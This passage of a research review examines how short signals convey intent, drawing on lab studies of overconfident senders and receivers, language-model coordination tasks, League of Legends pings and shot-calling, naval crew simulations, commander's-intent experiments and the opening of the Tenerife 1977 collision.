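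The sample was small. Yun and colleagues tested 28 students and dropped seven for reasons such as not taking the task seriously. Participants also had ten practice trials with feedback when they missed a better move, which may have taught some of them the trick. The receiver was a program, but participants were told it was intelligent and motivated to help. The experiment therefore shows how people choose a signal for a partner they believe is sensible, but not whether a human partner would have understood it.

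### Senders overrate their clarity

Senders are poor judges of whether a signal has worked. In an often-cited but unpublished 1990 study, Newton asked people to choose from 25 familiar songs and tap the rhythm for a listener. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but listeners named only 3 of 120. Listeners heard only the taps, without the melody that the tappers could hear in their heads.

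Speakers overestimate how well they are understood even when they use spoken sentences, which carry far more information than taps. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked speakers to convey one particular meaning of sentences they knew in advance were ambiguous, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", in which either person could have the gun. Forty pairs worked through 16 sentences, and after each one the speaker turned away and guessed whether the listener had understood. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, while listeners were right 61% of the time.

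The newspaper also reports that speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong in 46% of cases. Together with the other two figures, this would mean that listeners understood speakers more often when the speakers doubted it, so the overall gap of 11 points is safer to rely on.

Written messages lack tone of voice, and senders don't account for this. In one of five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger and colleagues, 2005), students sent a partner a series of sincere and sarcastic statements, either by e-mail or as voice recordings. Senders expected partners to identify the tone nearly 80% of the time in either medium. Partners did so about three-quarters of the time by voice but only a little over half the time by e-mail, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

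Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism. A writer who means to be sarcastic "hears" the sarcasm in the words and finds it hard to imagine reading them without it. But egocentrism cannot be the whole explanation. Keysar and Henly played recordings of their speakers to 37 other people who also knew the intended meaning, and these listeners estimated the success rate at 56%, slightly below the actual rate. If knowing the meaning were enough to make a sentence seem clear, they should have overestimated too. Keysar and Henly suggest that speaking takes up attention, and that speakers also overestimate how much the pauses and stresses they know they put in help listeners.

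Receivers also overrate their understanding, even though they don't know the intended meaning. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) repeated the speaking task with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers, who sat back to back. The listener chose among four possible meanings for each phrase. Speakers thought they had been understood 70% of the time and listeners thought they had understood 85% of the time, but listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time. Both partners believed a phrase had been understood in 61% of cases, and in almost half of those they were both wrong. So nearly three phrases in ten were misunderstood without either partner having a reason to ask or repeat.

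Part of this may be a statistical effect that has little to do with communication. People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, and someone who gets 44% right has more room to guess too high than too low. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) accept that this effect could explain some of the overconfidence they found among native Spanish speakers, who understood 42% of a Spanish speaker's intentions but believed they had understood 89%.

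But the same statistical effect should have made Italian listeners more overconfident about a Chinese dialect, which they found harder, than about Spanish. Instead, they overestimated their understanding by 40 percentage points for Spanish and 28 for the dialect. A familiar language seems to make listeners feel they have understood the speaker when they have only understood the words. Ren and colleagues also recount an earlier experiment in which speakers overestimated their spouses' understanding more than strangers'. If regular teammates do the same, they may be more accurate than strangers but still check too rarely.

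These results are a problem for any rule under which a receiver asks for clarification when its confidence falls below a threshold, because such a rule works only if confidence tracks accuracy. In Lau and colleagues' experiment, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.17 for listeners and 0.23 for speakers.

### Language models on similar tasks

Language models can form conventions with copies of themselves, but have had more trouble forming them with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on a standard task in which one partner describes a tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces, and the other picks it out of a grid. Partners took turns describing ten figures over 50 rounds, so each figure came up five times.

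| Pair | Accuracy at first | Accuracy at the end | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 by the end |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |

People soon shortened a description to something like "the ice skater". GPT-5 mostly listed triangles and angles, and its descriptions stayed the same length. Two copies of the model reused each other's wording and became almost perfect at the task, which shows that the model can settle on a convention within a conversation. It had little reason to shorten its messages because long ones carried no penalty.

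Jones and colleagues then told the model to use analogies and shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Accuracy rose slightly but remained well below that of human pairs, so length and style explain only a small part of the gap. Jones and colleagues think the rest arises because people and models interpret the figures differently, so a phrase that seems obvious to one does not help the other. They ran the first experiment in October 2025 with the model's reasoning effort set to low, and later models may do better.

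Other tests from the same period produced different results for pairs of models. Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used photographs of baskets and kept one partner in the describing role throughout. Jones and colleagues report that neither mixed pairs nor pairs of models formed conventions in that game, and that the models' accuracy fell over the rounds. *TRACE* (2026) describes a test by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs' scores rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds of tangrams, while pairs of five leading models showed no comparable improvement. Taking turns at both roles may have helped GPT-5, but the tests also used different models and pictures, so the cause is uncertain.

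In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own, and the rules limit communication to a small shared supply of hints. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi and found that even the best played worse than people and that the models' results depended on how the prompt framed the game. A small open model trained on Hanabi data closed most of the gap to the leading reasoning models and also improved at a separate group guessing game.

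In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), players had to divide up items without exchanging any signals, and lost out when both claimed the same one. The larger of two open models from OpenAI coordinated better than the smaller, but a higher reasoning setting improved neither payoffs nor joint welfare. Extra reasoning may give each player more arguments for its own choice without helping it find the one its partner will also consider obvious.

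The task in Huynh's *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) is the closest to a game ping, because the sender has to pick one signal from a fixed menu that nobody designed for the message. The target is a pair of objects among 100 possible pairs. For a grapefruit and a tap, "about the size of a football" fits best, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the pool. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits slightly worse but applies to only 231 objects, so it can give the receiver more information.

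Huynh scored each of seven models in three ways. In all 21 combinations, the model's choices depended reliably on which objects it had to describe. But in eight, its choices were no closer to either sensible strategy than random picks, and in five, it described the target worse than random picks did. A simple comparison of word similarity beat most of the models. A model can therefore respond consistently to its input without communicating anything useful about it, and a test of consistency alone would miss this failure. Huynh has not yet collected human results, so it is unclear how well people would do with the same menu.

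### Known payoffs and listed meanings

Almost all of these tasks give the receiver a list of possible meanings. The banana game has three boxes, the tangram game has a grid of figures, and Lau and colleagues showed listeners four meanings, one of which was always right. In a video game, a player who sees a ping on the dragon's pit has to think of the possible meanings, and may stop at "attack". That mistake can hardly occur in an experiment that prints the meanings on the screen. Lau and colleagues note that labelling every phrase as ambiguous gave their participants a warning that ordinary conversation does not, so the experiment may understate the problem.

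The tasks also settle most of the sender's intent in advance. A token or colour word only has to identify an object, because the players already know what to do with it. A player can't go too far in opening a box, or open it in a way the sender would have forbidden, so the experiments reveal little about how people infer the extent or limits of a request. Every player also knows that bananas are good and that their partner agrees, whereas teammates in a match may disagree about whether the dragon is worth a fight. The receiver has to allow for that possible disagreement when deciding what a ping meant.

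Nothing in the banana game or on the grid moves while the players think. Yun and colleagues' participants took five to eight seconds to choose one word, and a fight over the dragon could end in that time.

Real teams have the advantage of being able to talk back. Lau and colleagues consider their results directly relevant to one-way messages such as notes and e-mails, but only tentatively relevant to conversation, where listeners can ask questions and speakers can correct misunderstandings. An instruction typed to an AI agent is a one-way message unless the agent replies with a question. But being able to talk does not guarantee that people will do it well. Lau and colleagues cite a study of hospital shift changes by Chang and colleagues (2010), in which departing interns briefed their replacements about each patient. For 60% of patients, the replacement did not see the departing intern's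 most important point as most important, yet the interns still rated the handovers as high quality.

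## Game records and players' accounts of pings and shot-calls

Researchers have also studied short signals in real matches, through game records, interviews and voice recordings. The best-known result from game records is in *Ping to Win?* (Leavitt, Keegan and Clark, 2016), which found a concave relationship between ping frequency and performance in League of Legends. As the number of pings increases, performance rises at first, then levels off and finally falls.

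Lee and colleagues credit Leavitt with this finding but say the game was Heroes of the Storm, a rival battle arena. They have probably mixed up two studies. Guo, in *Understanding Emergent Non-Verbal Communication in the Delta Force Competitive Video Game*, places Leavitt's work in League of Legends and lists Heroes of the Storm as the subject of a 2023 study by Zheng and Farzan, *Use Ping Wisely*. Zheng and Farzan separated pings by type and, according to Son, Jang and colleagues (2025) in */UnmuteAll*, found that some types were associated with better team performance and others with worse. A total count combines these types, so we may learn little from it about any particular ping.

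### Why more pings need not mean more wins

Neither relationship shows that pings affect who wins. Win rates could rise and then fall with more pings, as Leavitt and colleagues found, even if pings had no effect. Suppose there were three kinds of player. Players who have lost interest send 5 pings a match and win 40% of the time. Players who are trying send 20 and win 55%. Players who are trying while their team collapses send 40, many of them complaints, and win 25%.

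The falling half of that graph is easy to believe. League of Legends players wait to return after each death, and the wait gets longer as the match goes on. Lee and colleagues saw players use this time to watch their teammates and comment on their mistakes, so a losing team has more to complain about and more time to complain.

Differences in skill could explain part of the rising half of the curve. Lee and colleagues cite public statistics showing that players use the "On My Way" ping 0.267 times a minute on average and 0.489 times at Master rank and above, or about 8 and 15 pings in a 30-minute match. Better players may ping more because they notice more that is worth reporting, and they would play better even without the pings.

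*Understanding Player's Gesture-Based Communicative Behavior in MOBA Games* (Zheng et al., 2023) examines each ping in Heroes of the Storm separately, recording the situation just before it and what happens immediately afterwards. Knowing this sequence narrows the possible explanations for what teammates do after a ping, but it doesn't show that the ping caused their actions. A player who calls for an attack has usually spotted a weak enemy, and teammates who can see the same enemy might have attacked anyway.

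Wuertz and colleagues (2017), in *Why Players use Pings and Annotations in Dota 2*, studied eight replays of another battle arena game and surveyed 167 experienced players. The players considered pings essential for winning, but not annotations, the lines they can draw freely over the map. Players remember the ping that came before a won fight but, like the researchers, cannot know how the fight would have gone without it.

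An experiment can test whether communication affects winning by controlling who may communicate. *Collection and Validation of Psychophysiological Data from Professional and Amateur Players* (2020) includes a very small experiment of this kind, in which one amateur and one professional team played League of Legends with and without team communication. Against human opponents, the two teams together won one of six matches with communication and three of six without it. If communication made no difference and the four wins fell at random among the twelve matches, the teams would win at least three of the six matches without communication about 27% of the time, so the result doesn't justify advising teams to play in silence.

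Vaddi and colleagues (2016) ran a larger comparison in Portal 2, a cooperative puzzle game in which two players can place pings and make their characters gesture. They compared voice, these built-in signals, both and neither. Son and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that players prefer voice for cooperation because it is fast, natural and possible to use while playing. However, a preference is weaker evidence than a better score, and players usually have more time to say a full sentence during a puzzle than during a fight over the dragon.

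### When players ping, and whom they distrust

Lee and colleagues watched 22 players in South Korea during ranked matches with strangers and asked them about their signals as they used them. Early in a match, when teammates are spread across the map, players pinged constantly, mostly to share updates, such as that an enemy had left their usual area, and seldom to tell anyone what to do. Players assumed that their teammates already knew their roles.

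The players also chose how to communicate based on how important the message was. They used pings for information that was not critical, relying on a shared understanding of the game to supply what the ping left out. When a message was too important to be missed or misread, some typed it out even though this interrupted their own play. Five of the 22 said that teammates easily miss, ignore or misinterpret pings.

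Riot added a vote to settle what a ping on the dragon meant, but it did little to help. Dozens of these votes came up in the matches, and none drew more than three voters. Some players hadn't noticed them, while others thought it was enough to move towards the monster or stay away. One player preferred to make a request and watch how the others reacted, but found their movements hard to interpret. Teammates sometimes started towards the player and then turned round, or pinged in reply and never came. A return ping acknowledges the request without committing the teammate to act on it.

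Most of the players valued well-informed communication in principle but distrusted strangers who talked a lot. They expected a talkative teammate to become abusive once the match went badly, even if the earlier messages had been friendly. One participant praised the positive attitude of a teammate early in a match, but that teammate later criticised others. Lee and colleagues conclude that players worried more about the team falling apart than about distraction. This suggests that too much communication could also hurt by making teammates stop listening to the sender. The distrust was mainly of typed messages, however, and players accepted a steady flow of pings as normal.

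Players also gave more weight to calls from teammates who were doing well. Those who were losing to their direct opponent held back from suggesting plans because they felt they had no right to lead. Weighting calls by score is sensible if the score reflects judgement, but a player who is losing to an opponent may also know the most about that opponent.

*Playing with Strangers* (Kou and Gui, 2014) gives a more positive account, based on interviews with 30 experienced League of Legends players who wanted to work with strangers through communication and coordination. Lee and colleagues saw few of the greetings and introductions that Kou and Gui describe. The culture may have changed in the decade between the studies, as one of Lee and colleagues' participants complained. Interviews also encourage people to describe how they like to play, whereas an observer sees the matches in which they don't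 bother to coordinate. Several of Lee and colleagues' 22 participants said that winning was no longer worth the effort of coordinating. None of the 22 ranked above Emerald, so the best players may behave differently.

### One ping with three meanings

The "Enemy Missing" ping, whose icon is a question mark, is a warning, but players also place it on a teammate as a reproach. *The Pleasure(s) of Griefing* (Gavagnin, Kato and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single death can set off a burst of question marks at the spot, a line of gibberish in the chat and a teammate moving into the dead player's area as an ironic form of blame. The ping can also express admiration. A Riot Games */dev* article on detecting players who ruin matches on purpose lists spamming the "missing" ping at a brilliant play among the things that make the game better.

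The receiver can usually tell these meanings apart from the place, the timing and the number of pings. Suppose that 95% of Enemy Missing pings are real reports and 5% are reproaches. Only 2% of the reports land where a teammate has just died, but 80% of the reproaches do. By Bayes' rule, a ping at that spot is a reproach with a probability of

0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 68%

In an invented example, reproachful senders repeat the ping in 60% of cases and other senders in 10%. If a repeated ping is then a reproach with a probability of about 93%, the receiver can be nearly certain of a meaning that the ping's label doesn't state. There is still about a 7% chance that an enemy really is missing nearby.

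A ping on a teammate in the middle of the map can express blame or praise. To tell which, the receiver must know both where the ping landed and whether the teammate has just died foolishly or escaped three enemies. Gavagnin and colleagues similarly note that the same League of Legends signal can be hostile, strategic or playful depending on when it comes. A count of question marks cannot separate these three uses, so the researchers are building software that finds pings and players' positions in match videos and lines them up with the chat.

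Guo, by contrast, writes that pings largely keep the meaning their designers intended. That may be true of most pings, and it was true of 95% in the example above. But the exceptions follow conventions too. Lopez analysed public streams of League of Legends matches and found that players extend the ping system and combine it with text to make a language of their own. Using a ping as a reproach works as well as any other convention, since the sender expects the receiver to take offence and the receiver usually does.

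Hostile pings also reduce the value of honest ones. One of Lee and colleagues' participants acknowledged that pings were vital, but muted a nearby teammate's pings after that teammate sent a barrage of question marks. This also blocked the teammate's real warnings. In the dragon example, where an ambush loses 20 points, missing a warning could do much more harm than an insult.

### What Riot changed

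In September 2023, Riot restricted a kind of ping that players were using to shame each other. Before then, a player could click on a dead teammate's countdown in the scoreboard to tell the whole team how long that teammate would be out of play. Cabreros (2023) wrote in *Patch 13.19 Notes* that a significant share of players did this for unconstructive reasons. After the change, clicking on a teammate's countdown, level, equipment or abilities showed the information only to the player who clicked. Players could still announce information about themselves, enemies and monsters to the team.

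After the change, the pinger still got the part of the signal they needed, but teammates no longer saw it. This also prevented some helpful announcements, such as telling the team to wait because a teammate's strongest ability would be ready in ten seconds. Cabreros's list covers only information in the scoreboard and interface, not markers on the map, so players could still put a question mark on a teammate.

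Riot removed another ping, "Bait", completely. It was meant to encourage teammates to lure an enemy into a fight that others could then join, but players hardly ever used it that way, according to ComicBook.com's *League of Legends Is Removing an “Unacceptable” Ping Soon*. The main menu described in LoL Theory's *How to Ping in LoL* (2026) no longer includes Bait but still includes Enemy Missing. This difference makes sense because the team loses little when a ping that players almost never use as intended is removed, whereas removing Enemy Missing would take away one of the two most common pings in the game.

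Dot Esports' *LoL players find more ways to BM following recent ping changes* reported new methods of taunting teammates soon after the scoreboard change ("BM" is short for bad manners). Any signal that both sides recognise as an insult can serve as one, so when one is removed, players switch to another. In a later Dot Esports report, a player objected that Riot kept taking pings away even though anyone could mute a teammate's pings with one click. But muting blocks every ping the teammate sends, including warnings that would still get through if only certain pings were restricted.

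### Callouts in shooters

Teams in shooting games rely more on speech. Each player sees the scene through their own character's eyes, so a teammate may be the only person who knows that two enemies have entered the middle of the map. The callout "two mid" works because the team has names for places on the map. If there are 30 named places and a callout reports one to five enemies, it can take 150 forms and carries at most log₂(150) ≈ 7.2 bits, fewer than the ten bits of a labelled ping. However, the listener can take in a callout without looking away from the fight.

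A callout gives the enemies' position when the caller saw them, so the listener must estimate how far they could have moved since. Listeners can also learn from silence. If a teammate is watching the middle of the map and says nothing, the middle is probably clear, but only if the teammate is alive, attentive and in the habit of calling out what they see.

Lee and colleagues review two 2012 studies, by Tang and colleagues and by Taylor, in which competitive players of shooters such as Halo 3 depended on callouts for crucial plays, and a missed or incorrect callout could seriously hurt the team. Guo describes map callouts as the usual way to coordinate in Counter-Strike. In League of Legends, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found players willing to go without information if that kept the team from quarrelling. The map already shows them much of what a callout would tell them, and a teammate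 who gives up is hard to replace.

Lee and colleagues report that players of the horror game Dead by Daylight developed codes to make up for the lack of direct communication, but found the codes' ambiguity frustrating. Guo studies Delta Force, a shooter in which strangers may cooperate with or betray each other. Players use gestures, movements and items to show whether they want to cooperate. The receiver must also consider that a friendly gesture may be deceptive, a possibility that does not arise between teammates who share a payoff.

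### One shot-caller or several

League of Legends offers voice chat only to players who enter a match as a group, so organised teams usually talk through a separate program. Son and colleagues recorded 45,660 utterances from 25 players on five such teams over 84 matches. Three teams were professional and had coaching in communication, while the other two were strong amateurs without it.

Software transcribed the speech and sorted each utterance into one of four types: information, a question, a directive such as "let's secure Baron", or a commitment such as "okay". Son and colleagues then recorded which players responded to which in 30-second windows around kills, major monsters and destroyed buildings. A window's density is the fraction of the ten possible pairs among five players that exchanged anything, so it is 0.1 if only one pair did and 1 if every pair did.

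The table expresses those densities as pairs of players, averaged over six common kinds of exchange. The rate of talk is each team's average number of utterances divided by its average match length. The last two columns are the players' own ratings on a 1-to-7 scale.

| Team | Utterances per minute | Pairs in exchange, out of 10 | "One speaker dominates" | "We communicate effectively" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
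| Professional A | 22.0 | 1.56 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Professional B | 13.3 | 1.17 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Professional C | 18.0 | 1.34 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Amateur A | 12.6 | 1.24 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Amateur B | 17.8 | 1.33 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Son and colleagues conclude that professional training generally leads to broader and more balanced communication, with team B as an exception. Team B's players complained that their coach had given them too little feedback. Son and colleagues also interviewed four experts from a professional team's staff, who preferred balanced communication because a team that relies on one speaker struggles when that speaker is missing. These interviews were based on the study's results, so the experts' opinion isn't independent support for the conclusion.

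The differences are small. In exchanges where one player gives a directive and another accepts, professionals averaged 1.23 pairs per window and amateurs 1.09. Professional team A supplied 41 of the 65 professional matches, so the comparison reflects its habits more than any other team's. The measure of balance also partly reflects how much a team talks. If a window contains only one exchange, one player has done all the sending, so the team looks centralised even if it has no leader. The two teams that talked least, professional B and amateur A, also had the most concentrated talk.

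Another weakness is how the software sorts utterances. It agreed with a human coach's labels 57.6% of the time, but labelling every utterance as information would have been right about half the time. The coach labelled 11% of utterances as questions in ten matches, while the software labelled 21% as questions across all the matches. Findings about who asks and who answers are therefore less secure than their p-values suggest.

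Directives followed by acceptance were among the rarest exchanges at the start of a match and became the second most common by the end. This trend is probably more reliable, since a steady rate of error is less likely to create it. Early on, players mostly need to know what is happening elsewhere, but later the team must decide together whether to fight for a monster. The spoken "okay" also gives the shot-caller a commitment, which the player watching teammates' movements could not get from a ping. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Tan and colleagues (2022) that linked similar sequences in typed chat, a suggestion followed by an acknowledgement, to stronger team cohesion.

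Other evidence favours a single leader. Inven Global's *How to improve team communication and shot calling*, a guide for Heroes of the Storm, warns that several people speaking at once can fill the channel with chatter that doesn't help the team win. Lee and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Kim and colleagues in which League of Legends teams with more hierarchical decision-making had higher collective intelligence. Son and colleagues themselves cite an experiment with a cooperative video game in which centralised groups adapted better when the best strategy kept changing. People at the edge of a centralised network were under less pressure to conform, so they came up with more varied solutions.

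These findings conflict less if reporting and deciding are separate jobs. Five people can report what they see while one person decides whether to attack the dragon. Simultaneous reports usually add information, but two simultaneous shot-calls can send half the team into the pit alone. However, the coaches of the professional teams that Son and colleagues studied told every player, regardless of role, to give directives and not just reports. Son and colleagues did not test whether either arrangement won more matches, so their data cannot show which is better. Their windows are built around kills, so they also leave out many successful calls to avoid a fight.

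### Whether better teams talk less

Musick and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 players for *Leveling up teamwork in esports* and found that experienced teams could talk less because they knew each other's skills and personalities well enough to predict responses. With strangers, players had to rely on their general experience of the game and of how its roles depend on each other. Similarly, the laboratory pairs cut their tangram descriptions from 20 words to 6 as they got used to each other.

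The recordings seem to contradict this, because two of the three professional teams talked more per minute than either amateur team. But "better" can mean more skilled or more familiar with each other, and Son and colleagues deliberately chose teams that had been together for less than a month. Their professionals were highly skilled but had hardly had time to learn each other's habits, and coaches had told them to share information immediately. The higher ping rates at Master rank fit this explanation too, since most players in ranked matches are strangers. Skilled players therefore seem to signal more, while familiarity may reduce the number of words a team needs.

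Both could happen in the same team. Son and colleagues counted utterances but did not measure their length, so a team that replaced one long explanation with three two-word calls would appear to talk more even though it used fewer words.

According to accounts from strangers' matches, silence may have nothing to do with good teamwork. Players in Lee and colleagues' study kept quiet to avoid a quarrel or because they were playing to relax. Buchan and Taylor (2016) interviewed players of several battle arenas and found that they associated the best performance with a balance of communication, which depended heavily on whether teammates were friends or strangers. A count of messages cannot distinguish a quiet team whose members understand each other perfectly from one whose members have given up on each other.

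Following the same players over time would separate the effects of skill from those of familiarity. Son and colleagues suggest using their recording system to track teams as they mature. If the players' accounts are right, professional team A should play no worse after a season together with fewer than 22 utterances a minute, or at least with shorter ones.

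## Crew simulations and accident reports on misread intent

Researchers can use simulators to compare how crews talk because every crew faces the same problem. The US Navy funded a series of simulator experiments after its cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, recounts that an officer on the ship passed on reports that the aircraft was descending, although that officer's own console would have shown it climbing.

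### Offering information before anyone asks

In *Adaptive Team Coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) tested whether training could help crews cope with pressure. Twelve crews of five worked through half-hour scenarios set in the Arabian Gulf, identifying aircraft and ships and deciding which were threats. A tactical action officer made the decisions, while four subordinates tracked contacts, identified radar signals and sent warnings. Some crews learned to notice signs of stress in each other and to send teammates what they would need before being asked. These crews improved more than crews without the training.

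In one version of the training, the leader also gave regular summaries of the situation. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994), which analyses what appears to be the same experiment, explains that once everyone has heard the leader's view, they only need to report what differs from it. The summary creates common ground, so later messages can be short.

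The usual measure of this behaviour is the anticipation ratio:

Anticipation ratio = information sent without a request ÷ information requested

A crew that volunteers 30 messages and makes 20 requests has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that members volunteer more than they request, which suggests that they are predicting each other's needs. Butchibabu (2016) describes a looser version that divides all communications by requests. That version can't fall below 1 because requests also count as communications.

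Sperry compared the four crews that observers had rated highest with the three rated lowest, using the scenarios that followed the training.

| Measure | Four best crews | Three weakest crews |
|---|---|---|
| All messages per minute | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Messages sent without a request, per minute | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Acknowledgements per minute | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Leader's requests for information, per minute | 0.51 | 0.23 |
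| Anticipation ratio, whole crew | 1.97 | 1.65 |
| Anticipation ratio, leader's information only | 0.84 | 2.36 |

The best crews had a higher anticipation ratio overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). Among leaders, those of the weakest crews had the higher ratio. Both groups of leaders volunteered information at almost the same rate, but the best crews' leaders asked for more than twice as much, which lowered their ratio. Sperry suggests that the best crews' leaders knew which further details they needed about a contact, such as its track history or altitude. The ratio counts even a well-chosen question as a failure of anticipation, so it could give a receiver a lower score for asking what a vague signal meant.

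The ratio also ignores whether the volunteered information was any use. A crew could double its score by reading out everything on its screens.

Some of the differences in the table may come from how the observers scored the crews. They listened to the crews' conversation while rating them, and several items were about making reports, so a crew that spoke up more would tend to score higher. Sperry also ignored which crews had received the training, so the best crews may have volunteered more because the training had just taught them to. And with over 50 measures of communication and only seven crews, two or three differences would probably pass the usual test of significance by chance.

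Butchibabu cites Entin and Serfaty's finding that crews make fewer errors under a heavy workload if they rely more on implicit coordination. Sperry's crews found this hard to do. Their anticipation ratio rose from 1.7 in the opening phase to 2.3 in the last in the quieter scenarios, but fell from 2.1 to 1.4 in the busy ones. The crews asked more as the pressure grew, when they had the least time to wait for answers.

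### The cost of talking

In *Communication Overhead*, MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty (2004) argue that the communication a team needs to stay coordinated takes both sides' attention away from the task. They argue that a team can reduce this overhead by dividing up the work so that members depend on each other less, and by anticipating each other's needs.

On the podcast MindWorks, which Serfaty hosts, a guest describes good teams that talked less than poor ones because members knew each other's roles and mentioned only what mattered. Sperry's best crews talked more, although a further test in the thesis cast doubt on the difference in total messages. As with the League of Legends teams, familiarity may explain why the two accounts differ, since Sperry's crews had shared only a few practice scenarios. Talking may also burden teams less than the theory implies. *Coordination, Overload and Team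 Performance* (Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues, 1998) found that management teams' success was predicted by how well they coordinated but not by how overloaded they were. But managers can usually read messages later, which a crew tracking an incoming aircraft can't do.

A much larger body of evidence suggests that the quality of a team's communication matters more than the quantity. *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?* (Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, 2018) combined 150 studies of 9,702 teams. Communication quality had a correlation of 0.36 with performance, and frequency had one of 0.19. Squaring these figures shows that quality accounts for about 13% of the variation in performance and frequency for about 4%. The strongest correlation, 0.52, was for "information elaboration", in which members explain and use what they share as well as passing it on. Counts of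 messages, such as the number of e-mails, had one of the weakest correlations, at 0.15.

These are correlations, and the measures of quality may be biased. Many of them ask team members how clear their communication was, and people overestimate how well others understand them. Team members who have just succeeded may also remember their conversations as clearer than they were. Marlow and colleagues found similar correlations whether team members or outside observers rated the communication, but they made that comparison for communication in general, not for quality alone. They also couldn't test whether performance rises and then falls as messages increase, as it did with pings in League of Legends, because too few studies reported the necessary figures.

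### Commander's intent

The naval crews could predict each other's needs because everyone's job stayed the same. Armies also have to prepare for plans that stop making sense, so an order includes a statement of the commander's intent. To let subordinates improvise, this statement gives the purpose of the operation and the situation it should bring about.

Good intent statements are hard to write, and even people who write them as part of their job tend to omit the limits of their intent. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) reviews an analysis by the psychologist Gary Klein of 35 intent statements from US Army exercises. Only eight explained the higher-level purpose of the mission, and more than a third of the text described the plan, which was already elsewhere in the order. Commanders used "anti-goals", the outcomes to avoid, less than any other component. Australian officers who rated the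 same components in a survey also put anti-goals last.

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well such statements work. Four US Army battalion commanders wrote orders for a simulated battle, and four company commanders in each battalion wrote their own orders to carry them out. The researchers then changed the situation in two ways. In one, something blocked the company's mission, but the company could still help achieve the battalion's goal. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly easily and had to decide what to do next. Each company commander thought aloud on video about how to respond. The battalion commander, who had already said what the company should do, watched the video and judged whether the response matched.

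This produced 32 decisions, of which the battalion commanders accepted 17 (53%). Shattuck and Woods rejected six of the 17. In three, the company commander made the right choice only because they misread the information. In the other three, the choice was substantially different, but the battalion commander felt the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches (34% of the 32 decisions).

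Company commanders who matched usually began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who didn't match seldom mentioned the statement. Some misjudged distances and times, so they chose a manoeuvre they could not have finished before the enemy arrived. Others overlooked information they had been given, refused to act until they knew more, or stuck to their original task while an event nearby put the whole battalion's goal at risk. Many of these errors came from misunderstanding the situation rather than the commander. The receiver has to combine the intent with the facts, and misunderstanding either one leads to the wrong action.

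Familiarity didn't seem to help. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not match more often. But the study included only 16 company commanders, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Stewart objects that the study counted a subordinate's decision as a success only if it matched the one solution the battalion commander had in mind. An intent statement can also be read as a boundary within which several solutions are acceptable. Under that reading, the three decisions "along the right lines" should count, which raises the rate to 14 out of 32, or 44%. Some of the 15 decisions that the battalion commanders rejected may also have been within the boundary, but nobody asked them. The 34% figure therefore measures how often subordinates guessed the commander's choice, and they probably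 respected his intent more often than that. Shattuck and Woods also don't report how often two battalion commanders would have agreed on what to do. If experienced officers reading the same order make the same choice only half the time, much of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement about tactics.

Still, a commander counting on a particular response needs to know that it may not come, and the usual check didn't reveal this. Before anything went wrong, every company commander had explained their orders to the battalion commander. The army calls this a backbrief, and Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me* recommends it to business leaders as a way to confirm understanding. The backbrief gave the battalion commanders a chance to correct a misunderstood plan, but the disagreements were about what to do once the plan had failed. Shattuck and Woods point out that the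 commander states the intent in one context and the subordinate applies it in another. They suggest asking subordinates how they would respond to hypothetical situations.

David (2026) describes research in which teams that trained with unexpected disruptions performed better in new conditions than teams that learned a standard procedure for each situation. Training with disruptions might have helped the company commanders who stuck to their original task.

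### Tenerife, 1977

The National Academies caution that most laboratory studies of teams use abstract tasks, inexperienced people and little stress, and look to aircraft cockpits for evidence about crises. Cockpits also have voice recorders, so investigators can often establish what a crew said and when, to the second.

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the runway at Los Rodeos airport in Tenerife, in cloud so thick that the tower could not see either. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so both had to taxi along the runway. The KLM aircraft had reached the end and turned round for take-off, while the Pan Am aircraft was still moving towards it.

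According to the Spanish investigators' report, the KLM first officer told the tower that the aircraft was ready for take-off and waiting for its clearance. The controller replied with a route clearance, which gives a crew the route to fly once airborne but doesn't permit them to take off. Confusingly, it included the words "right turn after take-off". The captain had already released the brakes when the first officer finished reading the route back and added, "We are now at take-off."

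The first officer apparently meant that the plane was taking off. The controller understood that it was in position and waiting, which was reasonable because a crew without permission to take off would normally wait there. He answered "OK" and, after a pause, "Stand by for take-off, I will call you." At that moment the Pan Am crew, alarmed by what they had heard, radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions overlapped, and the KLM crew heard much of this as a shrill noise in which the clearest word was "OK".

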